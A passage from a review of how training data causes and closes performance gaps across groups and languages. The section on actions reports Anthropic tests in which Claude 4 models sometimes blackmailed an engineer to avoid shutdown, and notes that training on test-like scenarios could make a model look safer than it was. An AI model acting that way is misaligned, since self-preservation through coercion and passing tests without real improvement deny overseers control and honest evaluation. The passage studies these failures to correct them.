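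If a model represents a request by its meaning and not only its wording, what it learns in one language can carry over to another, and small languages need fewer examples of their own. Pidgin did much better in *NaijaFacts* than you would expect from its few Wikipedia articles, probably because it shares much of its vocabulary with English.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) also found no detectable difference in overall accuracy between Persian and English versions of engineering questions when it tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For three of the models, the results ruled out a gap of more than five points. But the models answered up to a fifth of the questions correctly in only one of the two languages.

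Each model answered each version only once, so some of those changes may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently even in the same language. Transfer between languages is also easier on these exams than on questions about grief or local customs, because the formulas were identical in both versions and engineers use many of the same terms in both languages.

Both studies measure knowledge, which may transfer between languages differently from judgement about what to refuse. To test how that judgement transfers, a developer could align one copy of a model on English examples alone and another on the same total number of examples spread equally over ten languages. If the English-only copy behaved equally well in all ten, the behaviour would have transferred. If the second copy still behaved worse in some languages, unequal numbers of alignment examples could not be the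 cause.

### From conversations to actions

Assistants now also operate software, send messages and run code. A model that behaves well in conversation may behave badly when it does these tasks. For this problem, the developer knows the data and can retrain the model.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests. In one test, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' training against harmful behaviour had consisted of conversations without tools. The team concluded that the models had not learned how to act in the new setting and fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters, including those in science fiction. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

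The obvious remedy was to add examples of the missing kind. The team wrote thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the AI did not take the harmful option. They then tried answers that also explained the ethical reasons, and finally a different kind of data altogether, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice:

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions in the tests |
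|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good actions with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data contained only conversations, yet it worked as well as a dataset about 28 times its size that resembled the tests. It also improved behaviour in a broader audit. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test results but not the results of separate audits, so it could make a model look safer than it was.

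Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the right action. The second and third rows of the table are good evidence for this because the scenarios were of the same kind but the answers differed. The success of the advice data is harder to attribute to reasons alone, because a model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, so careful answers may have mattered as much as explicit reasoning.

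In another experiment, the team added descriptions of tools to its existing training conversations. The requests stayed the same and the tools were useless for them, but harmful actions still became substantially rarer. This supports the view that a lack of variety had caused part of the problem.

These experiments are stronger evidence of a gap in coverage than the hiring study, because the team changed the data and measured the result. A small set of conversations improved behaviour with tools more than a much larger set of scenarios with tools in which the AI simply did the right thing, so the remedy was not an equal number of examples from each setting.

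Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An assistant that behaves well in the situations its developers tested may therefore behave differently with users, languages or tasks they did not test.

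In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods were selected from many attempts, and each failure already had a public test to measure progress against. To find equally general fixes for unequal treatment, a developer would first need a comparable test for each group of users and each language.

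## Changing the data to close a gap

Developers who find a gap can change how many examples come from each group, which examples they use, how much weight each example gets, or which labels and measurements it includes. Each change addresses only some causes, and some changes close the gap by making the model perform worse for the better-served group.

### When a group's share matters

The direct way to test whether a group's share of the training data matters is to retrain a model on different mixes. Alloula, Jones and colleagues did this in *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (2025), using chest X-rays, skin lesion images and online comments. They split these collections into two groups in 19 ways, such as by patient sex or scanner type. For each split, they built eleven training sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.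 They then fine-tuned networks already trained on a random sample of the same collection, nine times per mix.

They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share grew. A slope of 0.05 means that accuracy is about five points higher when the group supplies all the training data than when it supplies none. Alloula and colleagues give a range of 0 to 0.05 in their main discussion, but some slopes were steeper when they retrained the whole network instead of its last layer:

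| Data and groups | Slope, last layer retrained | Slope, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women and men | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays, White and other patients | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Chest X-rays, frontal and side views | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| Chest X-rays, portable and fixed scanners | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Skin lesions, women and men | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| Skin lesions, source of the images | 0.020 | 0.129 |
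| Comments that do or do not mention sexual orientation | 0.000 | 0.094 |

The groups that benefited from a larger share of the training data were not always the ones usually expected to. Some groups that had been scarce in the earlier training gained nothing, and neither did some of the groups on which the network had performed worst.

Alloula and colleagues attribute the differences to how the network represents the groups before fine-tuning. They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell odd digits from even ones, with each digit coloured red or green. The network represented red and green digits almost identically, and its accuracy on one colour hardly depended on that colour's share of the data. It represented low and high digits differently, and its accuracy on either group dropped sharply as that group's share fell.

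They measure the separation with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let ε be an upper limit on this distance between the two groups' representations, among examples with the same label. If two training sets differ only in the groups' shares and developers retrain only the last layer, then for each group

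|change in the group's accuracy| ≤ 4ε + |change in overall accuracy|

With an ε of 0.02 and an overall change of one point, a group's accuracy can change by at most nine points. A small separation therefore guarantees a small effect, but the effect can also be small when the separation is large. The bound is loose. Low and high digits were 0.17 apart, which would allow a change of more than 68 points. In the skin lesion images, even randomly chosen groups were more than 0.25 apart, so the bound permits any change in accuracy.

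The experiments support the idea better than the bound does. In all three collections, groups that were further apart were more sensitive to their share of the training data. When the team forced a network to represent frontal and side views of the chest alike, the slope for view fell from 0.016 to −0.007. This is evidence for the mechanism, but the method is a poor remedy because accuracy also fell by more than ten points.

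Developers can also use the separation between groups to decide what to balance. Alloula and colleagues used two large models, each pretrained on more than a million images, to measure the distances between groups of X-rays, and predicted that the view and the scanner would matter more than sex or race. An even split by view or scanner raised the average group accuracy by more than two points, while an even split by sex or race did little. They compared each even split with a training set that had no images from one group, so correcting an ordinary imbalance would probably help less.

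Demographic balance may still matter in some cases. For skin lesions, the slope for sex was steeper than any slope for X-rays. The division into White and other patients is also too coarse to show whether the share of a particular ethnic group matters.

### A task where the share always mattered

Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, found a much stronger link between a group's share of the training data and performance on that group. They trained programs only on healthy chest X-rays, to flag images that looked different. If a group is scarce in the training data, its healthy X-rays look unusual too, and the program raises more false alarms.

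Across 1,560 trained models and three X-ray collections, each group's score rose in a nearly straight line with its share of the training data. The correlation was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. As women's share went from 0% to 100%, their score rose by about 0.09 and men's fell by about 0.05. Developers could therefore train on each extreme and estimate the scores for every mix in between, with an average error below 0.01.

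In the NIH collection, a model trained on equal shares of men and women scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. The gap was smallest when women made up 70% of the training data in one collection, 80% in another, and 100% in the NIH collection.

The choice of measure explains part of the contrast with Alloula's results. Meissen and colleagues used a version of AUC that combines the detection rate for all patients with the false alarm rate for one group, because a hospital would apply one threshold to everyone. When they calculated ordinary AUC within each group, a larger share of the training data no longer improved a group's AUC. Changing the share had mainly moved the whole group's scores up or down, with little effect on how well the program ranked patients within the group. Separate thresholds could correct some of this, but only where the hospital knows each patient's group and has enough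 patients in that group to set a threshold.

The task also differs, because a program that learns what healthy chests look like has to represent the anatomy of both sexes, while a classifier can ignore anything irrelevant to the disease. How much a model has already learned matters too. Alloula and colleagues found effects almost ten times as strong when they trained networks from scratch.

### More than an equal share

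If a model still does worse on one group when trained on equal amounts of data, developers can give that group more than an equal share. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* with networks that recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. With equal numbers of men and women, the networks did worse on men. With 80% men, the gap was 3.4 points smaller and overall accuracy was slightly higher. For chest X-rays, where balanced training had left only a small gap, the best mix had 60% women.

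Claucich and colleagues also simulated groups and randomly flipped more and more of one group's labels. The best share of training data for that group rose from 50% towards 80%, because averaging out more errors takes more examples. They identified the best mixes by comparing results, so the benefit may be smaller on new data.

When the total is fixed, more examples of one group mean fewer of the other. Take the two groups from the earlier worked example, where a group's variance is 90 divided by its number of examples, and the rest of the error is 0.06 for A and 0.11 for B:

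| Examples of A and B | Error for A | Error for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 2,000 | 0.105 | 0.155 | 0.050 |
| 1,110 and 2,890 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 2,000 and 6,000 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.020 |

Closing the gap without new data makes A worse by 0.036 and B better by only 0.014. Collecting 4,000 more examples of B leaves a gap of 0.02 but makes neither group worse. The hair colour result was better than this because overall accuracy rose, which can happen when the networks have already learned most of what they can about the easier group.

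Bell and Sagun put back images of faces labelled as Black that they had set aside to balance the dataset, and removed none from the other groups. This made the group about 1.6 times as large as each of the others. It narrowed the group's gaps more than keeping the balanced set and sampling the group's existing images twice as often.

New images therefore seem to help more than repeated ones. The comparison is inexact because putting back every image probably also changed the mix of ages, which the team had matched across groups.

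### Choosing harder examples

In *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, Pukowski and Osmani (2025) tested which kinds of extra examples help. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two photograph collections whose classes are kinds of object rather than groups of people, with the same number of training images in every class. They rated each image's difficulty by its margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, averaged over training. They then removed the easiest images from the easy classes and added images to the hard classes.

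Repeating existing images, or blending pairs of them, barely changed the gap between easy and hard classes in recall (the share of a class's images that the network recognises). Adding the hardest pictures from an image generator cut the gap from 4.3 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100, nearly twice the reduction from choosing generated pictures at random. In tests on smaller versions of CIFAR-100, adding real images that the researchers had held back cut the gap even more, by about four points.

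Average performance held steady or rose slightly, but the networks now predicted the hard classes more often, both correctly and incorrectly. This widened the gap in precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct. If the classes were diseases, the networks would correctly diagnose more patients with the hard one but also falsely diagnose more people without it. A more extreme version of the resampling reduced the recall gap further on CIFAR-100 but clearly lowered overall performance.

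Choosing examples by hardness also risks selecting mislabelled images, since these have low margins too. Researchers use such measures to find faulty examples. In a group with many wrong labels, the method could fill the training set with errors.

### Weights that stop working

Developers who cannot get new examples can make the existing ones count for more. Upweighting multiplies an example's contribution to the training loss, and upsampling draws the example more often. The two are equivalent on average. In the synthetic brain scans, weighting each combination of group and label equally was enough to remove the gap in sensitivity.

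The benefit of balancing classes can disappear in long training runs. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes and fine-tuned models until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. They measured accuracy for groups that combined a class with another feature, such as blond men. In the celebrity photographs, where other hair colours outnumbered blond by 5.7 to 1, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on and ended no higher than without balancing. This happened with both upweighting and upsampling, and also with a set of toxic and harmless comments.

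LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted to the rarest group. There were few blond men, and balancing either showed each one to the model far more often or gave each one far more weight. Cross-entropy adds to the problem because extra weight has little effect on examples the model has already fitted. Once the model gives a blond man's correct label a probability of 0.999, even a weight of 5.7 produces a gradient of only 0.0057 on that label's logit.

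Discarding images from the larger class avoids the repetition. This worked best for hair colour, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, but made results worse on a set of bird photographs. Land birds were the larger class there, and few of them appeared over water. Cutting the land birds to less than a third of their original number left even fewer of these photographs to learn from.

The researchers did better on the birds and the comments with a compromise, in which they discarded part of the larger class and upsampled the smaller one to make up the rest. Worst-group accuracies were 81.1% and 77.6%, respectively. Stopping training early also seems to prevent the collapse, but Bell and Sagun found that difficulty amplification peaked early in training, so developers have to check the worst group's accuracy throughout the run.

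### Links that balancing leaves or creates

Balancing a dataset changes more than each group's share of it. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff and colleagues, 2024) uses causal diagrams, which show which factors influence which, to study balancing. According to Alloula and colleagues, the paper identifies conditions under which balancing does not make a model fairer.

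Balancing one attribute may not help if the harmful link involves something else. In the X-rays that Alloula and colleagues used, fluid around the lungs appeared in 35% of the images from portable scanners and 11% of those from fixed ones. Including equal numbers of women and men, or of portable and fixed images, would not remove this link between scanner type and disease. To remove it, a developer would need fluid to appear in the same proportion of images from each type of scanner.

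Balancing can also create a link. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have a scan, and half of each group smokes. The disease affects 10% of the women who do not smoke, 30% of the women who do, 50% of the men who do not and 70% of the men who do. A developer balances sex and diagnosis by drawing 200 people at random from each of the four combinations:

| | Smokers before balancing | Smokers after balancing | True risk for smokers | Risk for smokers in the balanced data |
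|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 59% | 30% | 63% |
| Men | 50% | 48% | 70% | 61% |

Sex no longer predicts the diagnosis, but it now predicts smoking. This is because the balanced data contains all the ill women and only a quarter of the healthy ones, and ill women smoke more often. A model trained on this data would also more than double the predicted risk for women who smoke. The developer could correct the predictions afterwards using the true rates of disease, but only if these rates are known for both sexes.

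### Cleaner labels and better measurements

Changing each group's share of the data does not correct wrong labels. By the earlier formula for random errors, if a fifth of a group's labels are wrong, 1,000 examples are about as useful as 360 correctly labelled ones for learning to classify borderline cases. The developer could make up the difference by correcting the labels on the 1,000 examples or by collecting about 1,800 more of the same quality.

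If the label errors are systematic, only relabelling helps, and even then a gap can remain. In the breast MRI experiment, a gap between age groups remained after training on expert outlines.

The test labels need the same care. A model can make the same errors as the labels, and reviewing only the cases where the two disagree would miss those errors. Experts who have not seen the model's answers should therefore relabel a random sample from each group.

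When a gap comes from noise, adding a new measurement can close it even if adding examples can't. In the earlier example, more examples could not lower group B's error below 0.11, however many were added. A blood test that removed half of B's noise would lower it to 0.09, the same as group A's, with only 3,000 examples from each group.

The blood test has to be available for both groups when doctors use the model. If members of B are less likely to have had the test, for example because they live further from a laboratory, they will benefit less from it than the other group, even though they need it more.

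### Combining several models

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models, can narrow a gap without changing the data. Claucich and colleagues combined up to 20 networks trained on the same examples, varying only the random choices in training. With the 80% male mix, the ensemble narrowed the gap in hair colour accuracy by raising it 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women.

Averaging reduces variance, so it tends to help most where single models are least stable. It cannot remove noise or correct a mistake that all the networks share, such as one they learned from biased labels. It can also reverse a gap. For chest X-rays with 60% women in the training data, performance on women improved so much that large ensembles did better on women than on men, and the gap was smallest with only three networks. An ensemble of 20 also takes about 20 times as much compute to train and run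 as a single network.

### Removing information about the group

Another approach is to stop the model from representing the group, so it cannot use the group as a shortcut. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) applied this in *FairLLaVA* to models that write chest X-ray reports. They point out that several such models do worse on patients recorded as White, even though these patients are the largest group in the data, so a shortage of examples cannot be the reason. Their method trains a small classifier to guess age, sex and race from the model's internal state, then trains the model to make those guesses harder. They report smaller gaps on chest X-rays and skin images.

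The objection is that group membership can be linked to the outcome for good reasons. Suppose 30% of women and 10% of men have a disease. If the model's representations have the same distribution in both groups, it must flag the same share of each. If it flags 10%, it can be right about every man, but it misses at least 20 ill women in every 100. In general, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in how common the disease is:

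e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

where *e* is a group's error rate and π is the share of the group with the disease.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, compared this strict requirement with a weaker one, under which representations have to match only among people with the same outcome. They tested both on data in which they had enlarged the difference in outcomes between groups:

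| Data | Requirement | AUC | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | None | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Same for everyone | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Same within each outcome | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid in the lungs | None | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Same for everyone | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Same within each outcome | 0.83 | 0.02 |

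The strict requirement did great damage in the census data but halved the gap in the X-rays, where it did not remove all information about the patient's sex. A separate classifier could still guess sex from the representations with an AUC of 0.62, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suggest that incomplete removal explains many earlier successes, because models often hold more information about the group than they need, and reducing the excess can help. The results of Bhosale and colleagues fit this account, since their method also discourages the model from keeping such information but does not guarantee that none remains.

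The weaker requirement is the better of the two, but it also has a drawback. The risks predicted from the X-rays had been about equally accurate on average for women and men, with a difference of 0.01. Under the weaker requirement the difference grew to 0.07, so the same score meant a different risk for a woman than for a man.

Combining remedies does not always add their benefits. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, 2026) reports on a pneumonia detection model whose AUC was initially 0.045 higher for men than for women. Drawing the two sexes equally often in training cut this gap to 0.027, while training the network to hide the patient's sex cut it to 0.003. Using both methods together left a gap of 0.026 and widened the gap in sensitivity from 2.0 to 5.6 points. The test set had only 500 images per sex, and the margins of error on the remaining gaps include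 zero, so the results cannot show which method is best.

### Levelling down

The same study shows why the gap alone is a poor measure of success. Among 250 healthy patients of each sex, the original model raised 73 false alarms for women and 55 for men. After both remedies, it raised 69 for women and 63 for men. The gap shrank from 18 to 6, but two thirds of the reduction came from extra false alarms for men.

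Many object to levelling down because it harms some people and may help nobody. Claucich and colleagues note that deliberately lowering one group's results in medicine may violate the principle of doing no harm, even if the change benefits patients as a whole.

Measures meant to discourage levelling down can still reward it. Bhosale and colleagues divide a model's average score by one plus the gap between groups, so that uniformly poor results do not count as fair. If two groups score 0.90 and 0.70, the result is 0.80 / 1.20, or 0.67. Lowering the better group's score to 0.70 raises the result to 0.70, even though this helps no patient.

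The reply is that a gap can be an injustice in itself. This is clearest when people compete for something scarce. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are ill, and a model detects 90 of the men and 60 of the women. If a hospital can treat only 100 people and chooses them by lot from those detected, it will treat about 60 men and 40 women. If the model detected only 60 of the men, the hospital would treat about 50 of each. The same number of people would get treatment, but women would no longer get fewer places as a result of the model's higher detection rate for men.

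A gap can also be degrading. Suppose a border gate recognises most white travellers at once but sends many Black travellers to an officer. Sending everyone to an officer would not save the Black travellers any time, but it would stop the gate from singling them out in front of other people.

Neither argument applies when the hospital can treat everyone the model detects. In that case, lowering men's detection to 60 would leave 30 more men untreated without helping any woman. Levelling down is therefore defensible only where one group's advantage harms the other. Even then, a developer should first try changes that improve results for the worse-served group, and should report each group's results before and after any change.

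### Matching the change to the cause

Several causes can operate at once, so a developer may need more than one of these tests:

| Likely cause | Diagnostic test | Data change that can help | Data change that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat training with several seeds and enlarge the test set | None needed if the gap disappears | Choosing a new mix from one training run |
| Too few examples of a group | Check whether the group's error still falls as its data grows | New, varied examples of that group | Copies of the same examples |
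| Groups that need different rules | Compare a shared model with separate ones, each trained on enough data | Inputs that explain why the groups differ | Equal shares, if the model must still use one rule |
| An outcome that is harder to predict from the inputs | Check whether several kinds of model level off at the same gap, using accurate labels | A measurement that explains more of the outcome | More examples with the same inputs |
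| A model that favours the easier group | Compare the gap after joint and separate training | More examples of the harder group, especially difficult ones | Equal counts alone |
| A misleading cue, such as a chest drain | Equalise the cue in the test set, or mask it | Equal proportions of each label with and without the cue, in every group | Equal numbers from each group |
| Random label errors | Have experts relabel a random sample from each group | Relabelling, or more examples | Copies of the mislabelled examples |
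| Biased labels | Compare the labels with an independent measure of the outcome | Relabelling by a better standard | More examples with the same bias |
| Annotators who disagree | Collect many labels per item and record who gave them | Separate labels for each point of view | More votes for a single majority label |
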